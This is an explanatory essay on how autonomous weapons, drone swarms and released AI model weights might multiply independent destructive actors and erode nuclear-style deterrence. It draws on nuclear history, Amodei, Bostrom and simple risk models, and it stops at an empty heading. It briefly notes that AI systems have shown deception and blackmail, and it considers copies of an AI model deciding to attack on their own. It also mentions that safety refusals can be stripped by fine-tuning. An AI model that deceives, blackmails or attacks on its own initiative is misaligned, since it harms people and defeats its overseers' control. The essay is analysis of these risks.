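# How autonomous weapons and released AI affect the number of destructive actors and deterrence

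## Background on autonomous weapons, released AI and nuclear deterrence

Nine states have nuclear weapons: Russia, the United States, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They held about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* (2026). Armed drones have spread much further. In *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, counted 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in five years. These groups included insurgencies, militias, cartels and gangs.

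Nuclear weapons and armed drones do very different amounts of harm. A single nuclear warhead can destroy a city. ADF (2026), a magazine of the US military's Africa Command, reported that five soldiers and 50 attackers died when Islamic State West Africa Province, a jihadist group, used armed drones in four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian army positions in October 2025. The number of possible attackers still matters, because deterrence between nuclear powers relies on that number being small and on each attacker having a government to threaten and cities to lose. Cheap autonomous weapons and AI models that anyone can copy might give armed groups, individuals or even AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) some of the destructive power that only states used to have. There would then often be no clear target for a threat of retaliation. How far this is happening,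 and at what scale of harm, is disputed.

### Autonomous weapons, drones and swarms

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. As Anews points out in an explainer, it need not use AI. For example, a ship's gun that fires at any fast object on its radar can run on fairly simple rules. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and often with a human supervising, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

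A remotely operated drone has a human pilot, who watches a video feed, picks the target and decides whether to strike. A shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade is usually remotely operated, and it can be very deadly without any autonomy.

A drone with automatic terminal guidance is close to being an autonomous weapon. The pilot flies it to the area and marks a particular vehicle on the screen, and software steers it the rest of the way, even if jamming cuts the radio link. It is not an autonomous weapon in the sense above, because a human chose the target. The same drone would be one if it were sent down a road with instructions to hit any truck it found, possibly with no change in hardware.

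Diplomats have spent years on where to draw this line. The draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the work of a United Nations group of governmental experts, covers a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A human who sets the parameters of the target does not take the system out of the definition. In September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final text, the chair put two clarifications on record, which survive in an automatic United Nations transcript. One was that the definition turns on what a system is capable of, whatever its designers meant it for. The other separated a specific formation that soldiers have picked out themselves from a category of targets within which the machine does the picking. (States have yet to decide whether any of this will become binding law.)

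Under the capability test, a drone counts as an autonomous weapon if its software could choose a target, even when a pilot made the choice. Outsiders can rarely tell from a video or a wreck what the software could do. Anews similarly notes that public information often doesn't show how much humans were involved in individual attacks. Figures for autonomous weapons in use are therefore much less reliable than figures for drones.

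A drone swarm is a set of drones that coordinate with one another by sharing sensor data, dividing up targets and covering for drones that are lost. A hundred drones launched at the same time by a hundred pilots are a mass launch, not a swarm. The difference affects the number of destructive actors because the mass launch needs a hundred trained people, while a working swarm might need one or two. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says swarm technology is still in development. It has also warned, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), that non-state armed groups may acquire or modify autonomous weapons built to attack people.

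### Released AI models

An AI model like those behind chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model. The developer can then refuse a request, watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights online, because anyone can download an exact copy and run it on a machine the developer cannot reach. The developer can delete its own file and take down the download page, but other people will still have their copies. Theft has the same result, so the term "released AI" covers models whose weights have been either published or stolen.

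Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it. In *AI and the A-bomb*, the policy researchers Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe that users can easily and cheaply remove this safeguard by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. They add that many models one generation behind the best were free to download at the time.

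Governments can influence who trains a leading model, because training one takes large numbers of advanced chips. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China together account for more than two thirds of the world's supply of computing power. Governments can do very little about who has a model once it is released. Hardware still limits its use somewhat, because the largest models run only on expensive machines that most individuals do not own.

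A released model mostly gives its user knowledge and labour, in the form of explanations, plans and software. Uplift is the resulting increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task. It depends on what the person was missing, so the model may help a great deal if they lacked only an explanation but hardly at all if they lacked a rare material.

### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

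Deterring an attack means persuading the would-be attacker that it is not worth making. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm the attacker afterwards, for example by promising to bomb the capital of any state that launches a missile. Deterrence by denial means making the attack unlikely to succeed, for example with air defences that would shoot the missile down.

A rough calculation shows how the two differ. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *s* and then brings a gain *G*, while retaliation follows with probability *r* and costs the attacker *C*. An attacker who calculates holds back when

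*r* × *C* > *s* × *G*.

Denial lowers *s*, while punishment raises *r* or *C*. Nuclear weapons make *C* so large that even a doubtful threat of retaliation can deter. If an attacker would lose a hundred times as much from retaliation as it could gain from the attack, any chance of retaliation above one per cent outweighs even certain success. Punishment can fail when nobody can establish who attacked, because *r* falls towards zero, or when the attacker has no territory or expects to die anyway, because *C* shrinks. The inequality does not apply to an attacker who does not weigh losses at all.

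To retaliate, the victim must also have weapons that survive the attack. Early in the nuclear age, a surprise attack might have destroyed an enemy's bombers on the ground, which gave each side a reason to strike first in a crisis. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb such an attack and still hit back with devastating force. The United States first sought it by keeping some of its bombers in the air at all times, which was expensive and fragile. Ballistic missile submarines, which the US Navy introduced around 1960, worked better because no attacker could expect to find and sink them all.

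Once both sides have a secure second strike, either can destroy the other but would be destroyed in return. This is called mutual assured destruction. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, coined the phrase in 1962 for its acronym, because he thought the arrangement was mad. Under this arrangement, a good defence can increase the danger, because a state with a working missile shield has less to fear from retaliation, and its rival then has to worry about a first strike. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict limits on anti-missile systems in 1972.

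Mutual assured destruction is still in operation. SIPRI estimates that states have deployed 4,012 warheads with their forces and keep just over half of those on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nobody can test whether mutual assured destruction prevented a third world war, since there was only one Cold War. Its preconditions are that satellites and radars can detect a ballistic missile launch, that only a handful of governments could have ordered it, and that all of those governments have a great deal to lose.

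### Why nuclear-armed states stayed few

Few people in the early 1960s expected the number of nuclear-armed states to stay as low as it has. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, US President John F. Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons.

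Robert Gard, a retired US lieutenant general writing for an arms control group, pointed out in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (2012) that the actual number of nuclear powers was five in 1968 and is nine now. The number has sometimes fallen. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their soil. Kennedy's forecast was conditional, though. Asked about a nuclear test ban, he said the ten powers would come "unless we are successful". Five months later the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a partial ban. It still allowed underground tests, so it can hardly explain the whole gap between 25 and nine.

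Few states have nuclear weapons, in large part because the material is hard to get. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a state can produce these only with enrichment plants, or with reactors and plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. These facilities are expensive, and few states have them. They are also hard to hide. Klyman and Piliero note that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to spot when they cross borders, and that foreign intelligence services watch the few states with the technology. International inspectors also monitor many of the plants. A state that builds a bomb still needs an aircraft or missile to deliver it, and export controls restrict the trade in missiles.

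The line between peaceful and military nuclear work is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero describe. Civil fuel plants also enrich uranium, though to lower levels, and France has long reprocessed spent fuel for its power stations. A country can therefore come close to a bomb by lawful steps, and Gard warned in 2012 that many nations could reach the point of producing one at very short notice. If so, there are only nine nuclear-armed states in good part because other capable governments chose not to build a bomb.

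Alliances gave some countries one reason not to build nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary, and an ally that believed the promise had less need of a bomb. Some allies still wanted a part in the arsenal that protected them. At the same news conference, Kennedy discussed a shared NATO nuclear force, which he said was meant "to meet a need which they've suggested", referring to the Europeans. The force was never created.

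Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers undertake to work towards disarmament. The four other states with nuclear weapons are all outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it, and North Korea withdrew. The treaty may have stopped its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, but the record fits almost as well with states staying out because they wanted a bomb, and the two explanations are hard to distinguish.

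These constraints are much weaker for drones and released AI. Every new bomb needs its own fissile material, but copying a model takes only disk space. Brookings' *Cascading chaos* (2022) argued that nuclear weapons require money, natural resources and scientific expertise on a scale that AI-based weapons do not, and much of the AI technology is sold openly. Alliances and treaties restrain governments, but cartels are not party to them.

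### The Nth Country Experiment

The list above omits one brake, secrecy about how to design a bomb. In the 1960s the US government tested how much protection this secrecy gave. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California had a few young physicists act as the weapons programme of an imaginary "Nth country", the next state that might want a bomb, starting in the spring of 1964. They had recent doctorates and could use only open literature. The laboratory had them communicate with their overseers in writing so that experts' facial expressions would not give away hints. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

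The physicists had a design by the end of 1966, after about three person-years of effort. It went through a "hypothetical test" in the spring of 1967. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. The physicists judged the design credible without a real test, but they did not see how an untested thermonuclear weapon, which is far more powerful, could be credible.

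An appendix on costs listed plutonium production as the major expense. It estimated about $60 million in the money of the time for the reactor and processing plants, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the wages of several hundred people. The design work took three person-years, so plutonium production was fairly clearly the bottleneck. The Archive's editors agree that access to fissile material is still the most significant barrier.

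The experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Nobody built the device. Two Livermore scientists wrote a critique of the design, most of which censors have blacked out, and the Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the designers' confidence. The physicists also had the laboratory's computers, and Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it. He placed these three in the top quarter of their profession in the United States. He also disputed the belief, common after the Second World War, that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. He argued that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that the understanding needed to use them is much harder to pass on. Historians of science call this understanding tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work alongside others who know how.

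Even with those caveats, the result is evidence against relying on secrecy alone, and against assuming that an AI model's technical knowledge puts a nuclear bomb within reach. Sixty years ago it was already possible to obtain a design without AI, but not the plutonium. Selden, who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, thought a terrorist group could manage a bomb only if it was technically skilled and had "a lot of resources". An armed drone needs nothing as hard to obtain as plutonium. Its motors, cameras and flight controllers are consumer goods, and most armed groups already have explosives.

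## What counts as an independent destructive actor

A destructive actor is a person, group, state or machine that can cause harm above a stated threshold and can decide whether to do so. One more such actor adds to the danger by itself only if it is able to cause the harm, is willing to cause it, and can decide to do so without anyone else's consent.

The ability to cause destruction is a matter of degree and requires more than knowledge. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* lists money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge among the limits on who can misuse a biological discovery. It notes that only large state-like actors could build nuclear weapons, even with perfect knowledge, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in banking software.

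Actors are usually willing to attack only under certain conditions. The nine nuclear-armed governments would presumably use their nuclear weapons in reply to a nuclear attack and for little else, while a cult that wants the world to end would attack unprovoked. Both are willing in some sense, but a threat of retaliation deters only the governments. Willingness is also hard to observe and can change quickly, so most counts include everyone who could attack, willing or not.

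An independent destructive actor is the smallest set of people who could carry out an attack even if everyone else objected. This set counts as one actor whether it is one person or a whole chain of command.

### How the count depends on the harm threshold

Almost anyone who can drive could reach a threshold of ten deaths. One man with a lorry killed 86 people in Nice in 2016. Far fewer actors could kill a thousand people, though they aren't all states. On 11 September 2001, 19 al-Qaeda hijackers killed almost 3,000. The actors able to kill a million are probably the nuclear-armed states and perhaps a few governments that could run a serious biological weapons programme.

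The claim that there are more destructive actors than before is vague unless it specifies a scale of harm. ACLED counts 469 armed groups that have used drones, with no minimum number of deaths. If the minimum were a thousand deaths per attack, the count would apparently be zero, because no armed group is known to have killed that many people in one drone attack. The count also depends on the period over which deaths are added up. A militia with a steady supply of small drones may kill a thousand people over several years without ever killing more than 20 in a day. Nuclear deterrence is mostly meant to prevent a single devastating attack, so the natural unit for comparison is one attack or one coordinated set of attacks.

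### Hard cases

If a state arms a militia and can physically block its attacks, only the state counts as an independent actor. The United States has fitted its nuclear weapons in Europe with coded locks since the 1960s, so an allied crew with a bomb under its aircraft still needs an American code to use it. If the state can only threaten to stop supplies, the militia can keep attacking and is an independent actor until its stocks run out. The United States gave Afghan fighters Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in the 1980s, had no way to disable them afterwards, and ended up trying to buy them back. A state that supplies armed drones without a remote lock also has no way to disable them remotely.

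A commander is not an independent actor if the crews might refuse an order and the attack would fail without them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. If the captain needed that officer's agreement, the independent actor was the group of officers. But refusal prevents an attack only if enough people refuse. If three of a hundred drone pilots refuse, the other 97 can still attack.

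A person who controls a swarm of drones counts as one actor, however many drones it contains. More drones increase the harm this person can do, and may take it past a higher threshold. Drones that choose their own targets are still not actors, because the person has already decided to attack and the software only selects the targets.

Actors are harder to count when they use copies of the same AI model, because the number depends on who controls the copies. If a thousand people each use a copy as a tool, there are up to a thousand human actors, but if one person runs all the copies, there is only one. Someone who depends on a model that its developer can withdraw is not fully independent, because the developer has some power to stop them. Releasing the model removes that power.

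Copies of an AI model would themselves be actors only if they could decide to attack without a user's instruction. AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and other behaviour that their developers did not want. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a future model whose millions of copies could each act independently on unrelated tasks or work together as human colleagues do. Such copies would count as one actor if they all followed one plan and could not depart from it, and as many independent actors if they had separate plans, since none would need another's consent. Even with separate plans, their decisions to attack would not be statistically independent, because the copies share the same weights and whatever leads one to attack would probably lead others to attack in a similar situation.

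### Motive and ability

The worry that technology could give individuals the power of states is older than today's AI. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described it in an April 2000 *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". The Register (2000) reported that his main concern was destructive self-replication in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. An engineered virus, for instance, copies itself, so its maker needs no arms factory. In a passage that Amodei quotes, Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large. The new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and he foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", a phrase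 quoted in Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied to Joy in a chapter headed *The Invisible Future*. They accepted that he was no Luddite but thought he had tunnel vision, because he projected the technology forward and left out social factors. Twenty-six years later, no individual has done what Joy feared. That is consistent with their reply, but also with the technology developing more slowly than he expected.

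Amodei builds on Joy's argument. Mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and he suggests that people with one may currently be less likely than average to have the other. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that an AI model could guide the loner through the whole process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. People with the motive would then no longer be less likely to have the ability.

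Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten thousand has the ability and one in ten thousand has the motive. In a world of eight billion people, about 80 would have both if the two were unrelated, and fewer if they were negatively correlated. If everyone had the ability, 800,000 people would have both.

Amodei gives three examples of skilled attackers, whom he considers rare. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have organised the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but lacked the ability, even though Seiichi Endo, who led the work, had trained in virology at Kyoto University. (Amodei calls Endo the cult's leader, but that was Shoko Asahara.)

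There is evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against a negative correlation between skill and the desire to attack. Amodei attributes this to a selection effect. If successful attacks need skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, even if skilled people seldom want to attack. This explanation is coherent, but it also means that a list of known attackers provides little evidence for or against the correlation.

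### Whether violent people would use the new tools

Amodei says the best objection to his argument, which he has rarely seen raised, is that a tool may be useful in principle without matching what violent people want. A biological attack could well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent individuals. It might also take months of patient work, even with an AI model explaining each step.

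He gives some evidence for the objection himself. Serial killers were very common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the following two decades. He attributes the shift to murderers copying one another, not to a change in technology. If so, a method can be available for a long time without many people using it.

Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Murderers' preferences can change for no reason, and people have already used AI models in other kinds of attack. Some terrorists are also patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Even if the motive is extremely rare, one person with it is enough. Advances in biology might also allow attacks on selected populations, which would attract people who don't want to kill at random. He thinks an attack is unlikely immediately after the means become widely available, but he sees a serious risk of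 one across millions of people over several years.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and holds that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. The record of low-skill violence suggests that only a small fraction of people are willing to commit it. Driving into a crowd takes almost no ability, and very few of the people who could do it ever do. But a small fraction of a very large population can still be many people.

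Amodei's reply is more convincing for organised groups than for loners. The hijackers had al-Qaeda's money, training and discipline behind them, so the patience he points to may be found more in hundreds of groups than among billions of individuals. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson, who both think AI companies concentrate too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and terrorist groups.

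Sandberg and Nelson (2020) had earlier asked a more general form of this question in *Who Should We Fear More*, which compares the biological risk from many poorly resourced actors with the risk from a few powerful ones. Their model treats an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. Someone with one chance in ten at each step has one chance in a million of completing six unrelated steps, but one in a hundred of completing two. When the chain is long, a successful attack is more likely to come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the chain gets shorter, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. On this model, AI would matter most if it removed steps or made amateurs much better at each one.

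The objection about motive is weaker for drones. They don't infect whoever launches them, they can be aimed at particular people, and they suit military fantasies well. But a drone attack does far less harm than a plague.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

The Livermore physicists in the Nth Country Experiment could design a bomb but would have needed plutonium to build it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world without that barrier. In that world, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

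In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard would want to keep his discovery secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government banned nuclear physics, physicists left without work would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would find the method anyway. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries, with frequent police raids and harsh punishments. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

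Most people would never use such a bomb, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. The danger depends on how many of them are able to do so. Bostrom also includes extortionists among those who might destroy cities in his story. They want something, so they might be open to threats or bargaining, unlike a nihilist who wants to see what happens.

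Bostrom's broader hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world with limited preventive policing, limited global governance and a wide range of human motives. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The remedy he discusses, far more surveillance and global governance, is at least as controversial as the hypothesis.

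The more harm each actor can do, the fewer capable actors it takes to destroy civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions from a single release, he thinks someone would probably destroy civilisation within a few years. Armed drones are easy to get, but they do far too little harm to reach his threshold of 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people. Even attacks that killed a thousand people each would have to succeed more than a million times to reach it.

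The thought experiment assumes that mass destruction is easy, so it cannot show that any real technology will make it so. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018) was sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned of the drawbacks of relying on stronger governance. The astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation. This would reduce people's willingness to cause mass destruction but not their ability, and it would have to work almost perfectly wherever one attacker is enough.

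### Autonomous weapons and the concentration of power

Autonomous weapons may also concentrate power in fewer people, because a ruler with enough of them might not need soldiers' consent to massacre civilians. Without such weapons, a ruler needs soldiers who will obey, and soldiers sometimes refuse. In August 1991, special forces in Moscow declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. But refusal doesn't always prevent an attack. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, his superiors replaced him and the army went in anyway.

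Amodei discusses drone armies mainly under this heading, while his chapter on destruction by small groups is mostly about biology. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by a powerful AI, that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. He mainly fears that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run such a force without anyone else's cooperation. He applies this to democracies as well, because tools that need so few operators might bypass the safeguards against using the military at home. No such force exists, and Amodei notes that most drones used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous.

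He worries more about the seizure of power than about destruction by small groups, and he explains that the two dangers come from different actors. The strongest actors are the most dangerous when it comes to seizing power, because whoever seizes it has to overcome everyone else. Destruction requires only a kind of harm that is much easier to inflict than to prevent, so the danger there comes from the most numerous actors.

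When a ruler automates an army, an attack no longer requires the cooperation of soldiers. The ruler and soldiers together counted as one independent actor, and the ruler alone still counts as one, but the number of people who could stop the attack has fallen from thousands to a handful. A count of independent actors would not reflect most of this change, so a steady count is poor evidence of safety.

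Machines that replace soldiers can also replace a terrorist's accomplices, so the same technology can both concentrate destructive power and spread it. Which effect is larger probably depends on cost. Drones made from consumer parts tend to spread this power to more actors, while forces that depend on large factories and data centres give an advantage to those who already own such facilities.

### The main argument

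The argument that these technologies undermine deterrence has five premises. In each of them, *T* is the same harm threshold.

1. Autonomous weapons and released AI give many more actors the ability to cause harm above *T* without anyone else's consent.
2. Some of these actors are willing to attack.
3. Threats of retaliation do not restrain them, because nobody can identify them, they have little to lose, or they do not weigh losses.
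4. Defences do not stop enough of their attacks.
5. Monitoring and treaties do not reach them before they attack.

If all five are true, attacks above *T* become more likely, and deterrence of the kind that nuclear powers practise cannot prevent them.

The premises have to hold for the same actors and the same *T*. Drones make premise 1 easy to accept at ten deaths, and "easy nukes" shows how bad the conclusion would be for a city, but evidence at the scale of ten deaths is not evidence at the scale of a city. The standard for premise 4 also changes with the scale of harm. A defence that stops nine attacks in ten would save many lives if each attack killed ten people, but it might be nearly useless against a germ if one successful release is enough.

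## How the risk changes as actors multiply

The number of capable actors matters because even very restrained actors become dangerous in large enough numbers. Suppose *N* actors can each carry out an attack above a given harm threshold, and each does so in a given year with probability *p*. One actor holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If the decisions are statistically independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one attack in the year is

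1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 0.001, the chance of an attack in a given year is about 0.9 per cent with nine actors, the number of nuclear-armed states. It rises to 39 per cent with 500 actors, slightly more than the 469 armed groups that ACLED has counted using drones. With 10,000 actors an attack is nearly certain, since the chance of a year without one is about 1 in 22,000.

As the number of actors grows, the total risk stays constant only if each actor becomes far more restrained. Keeping it at 1 per cent a year requires a *p* of about one in 900 for each of nine actors, but about one in a million for each of 10,000. Even a total risk of 1 per cent a year amounts to a 63 per cent risk over a century.

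Nobody has measured *p*, though the nuclear record sets a loose limit on it for governments. The nine nuclear-armed states have had their weapons for a combined total of about 500 years, and no state has used one in war since August 1945. The chance of such a record is 61 per cent if *p* = 0.001 and 5 per cent if *p* = 0.006. The record is therefore consistent with any value from zero to roughly 0.006, and it provides no evidence about cults or cartels.

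The formula is of little use at a threshold of ten deaths, because armed groups kill ten or more people at a time so often that at least one such attack a year is already certain. More actors still mean more attacks, and the average number is *N* × *p*.

### Actors who differ and actors who attack together

Real actors do not all have the same *p*. Suppose one of 500 actors has a *p* of 0.5 and the others would never attack. The average *p* is 0.001, and the chance of an attack is 50 per cent, compared with 39 per cent if all 500 had a *p* of 0.001. Differences between actors raise the risk for a given average, though here not by much. They matter more for prevention, because stopping that one actor would eliminate the risk, while stopping one of 500 identical actors would barely reduce it.

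The average *p* may also change as *N* grows. Late adopters could be less cautious than early ones, perhaps because a cheap weapon reaches people who could never have run a large programme. If a tenth actor with a *p* of 0.01 joins nine with a *p* of 0.001, the risk more than doubles, from 0.9 to 1.9 per cent. But late adopters could also be less dangerous, because people who badly want to do harm probably look for the means first, and many who get them later do so incidentally, by owning a hobby drone or a general-purpose AI model. Ten thousand such people could add less to the risk than one committed group, so a raw count of people with access is a poor guide to the risk.

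Most of the alarming numbers depend on the actors' attacks being statistically independent. Each actor's average *p* is 0.001 in every column of this table. If all the actors attack in the same years or not at all, the annual chance of an attack stays at 0.1 per cent however many there are. If they are less strongly correlated, a shared cause such as a regional war or a new ideology might raise everyone's *p* to 0.01 in one year out of ten, with no attacks in the other nine.

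| Actors | Statistically independent | Shared cause one year in ten | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 39% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10% | 0.1% |

The average number of attacks is the same in all three columns, and with 10,000 actors it is ten a year. If the actors are statistically independent, those attacks are spread fairly evenly over time, whereas perfectly correlated actors do nothing for about a thousand years and then all attack at once. Correlation therefore makes bad years rarer but far worse, and the combined harm may pass thresholds that no single attack would reach. Copies of one AI model might be almost perfectly correlated, if they could decide to attack at all.

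One attack can also provoke others. If each attack inspires another half an attack on average, each initial attack leads to an average of two, counting itself (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each inspires one or more, the expected total keeps growing until actors or targets run out. Copying does not change the chance of at least one attack, because it requires a first attack. Amodei's example of murderers imitating one another is a reason to take copying seriously, at least among individuals. An attack might also discourage others by horrifying potential supporters or setting off a crackdown. The formula covers neither copying nor discouragement, since it keeps *p* fixed.

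### Sotos's model of how long a civilisation lasts

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the same formula to weapons that could end civilisation. He wanted to know why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, and suggested that most of them might destroy themselves once biotechnology gives many individuals the means to do it.

His model has two parameters. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilisation, and *P* is the yearly probability that each of them uses it. These are *N* and *p* at a very high harm threshold, with accidents and blunders included in *P* as well as malice. Civilisation survives for *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). Setting this to one half and solving for *y* gives the median survival time, which for small *P* is about

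0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years.

The 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded. The risk reaches 1 per cent after about a seventieth of the median time.

Sotos puts *E* at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how high it could go, he searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He thinks a few innovations could raise *E* to 10,000. If *P* were one in ten million, the median survival time would then be 700 years, and the risk would reach 1 per cent in about ten years.

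In his most worrying case, future hospitals employ a million people to write therapeutic viruses for individual patients. Keeping the risk below 1 per cent for ten years would require a *P* of less than one in a billion, "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". Growth in *E* shortens all these times. A median of 600 years falls to about 190 if *E* grows by 1 per cent a year.

The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are mostly guesses. Writing genetics papers shows that someone can work in a laboratory, but building and spreading a pathogen that ends civilisation is much harder. Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms, and the technique that would give them this power is hypothetical. He also has no data for *P*. If his estimate of one in ten million is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the 700 years become either 700,000 years or about eight months. The model treats defences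 only as a reduction in *E* and assumes that every use of the weapon ends civilisation, so it leaves out learning from near misses.

Sotos calls his survival times a best case for a given average *P*, because any spread in *P* would shorten them. This is true if *P* varies between actors, as in the example of the 500, but not if everyone has the same *P* and its value is uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance that everyone's *P* is 0 or 0.002. With 10,000 actors, civilisation then has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the year, against almost none if everyone's *P* is known to be 0.001.

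### The unilateralist's curse

Adding actors can increase the risk of harm even when all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of agents who could each take some step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent estimates the step's net benefit, with some random error, and goes ahead only if the estimate is positive. If the step would do more harm than good, each agent has some probability *p* of mistakenly thinking it worthwhile. Only one of the *N* agents has to make that mistake, so the chance that somebody goes ahead is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

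Suppose the true value of a harmful step is −1 and agents' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An agent takes the step only if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one agent takes it is 16 per cent with one agent, 50 per cent with four, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with 20. (Twenty is the number of countries in one of the paper's examples, where 19 reject a plan to cool the planet with sulphate aerosols and the last one does it anyway.) Although the average estimate gets closer to the truth as the group grows, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to get further from the truth.

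Agents can correct for this without talking to one another. Each can ask how good the step would be if everyone else thought it a bad idea, and require a higher estimate before acting. In a version by Bostrom and colleagues where steps are as likely to be good as bad, an agent on its own should act on any positive estimate, but two agents should each wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and four for at least 1. The correction works only for agents who want to do the right thing and know roughly how many others face the same choice. The curse itself depends on the agents' errors being statistically independent, so extra agents add little risk if everyone has relied on the same mistaken report.

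The release of AI models could follow this pattern. If several developers have similar models and each decides whether to release its model based on the public good, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, because one release makes the capability available to everyone. If that developer underestimates the risk, its well-intentioned release could increase *N* for attackers.

### Deliberate and accidental nuclear war

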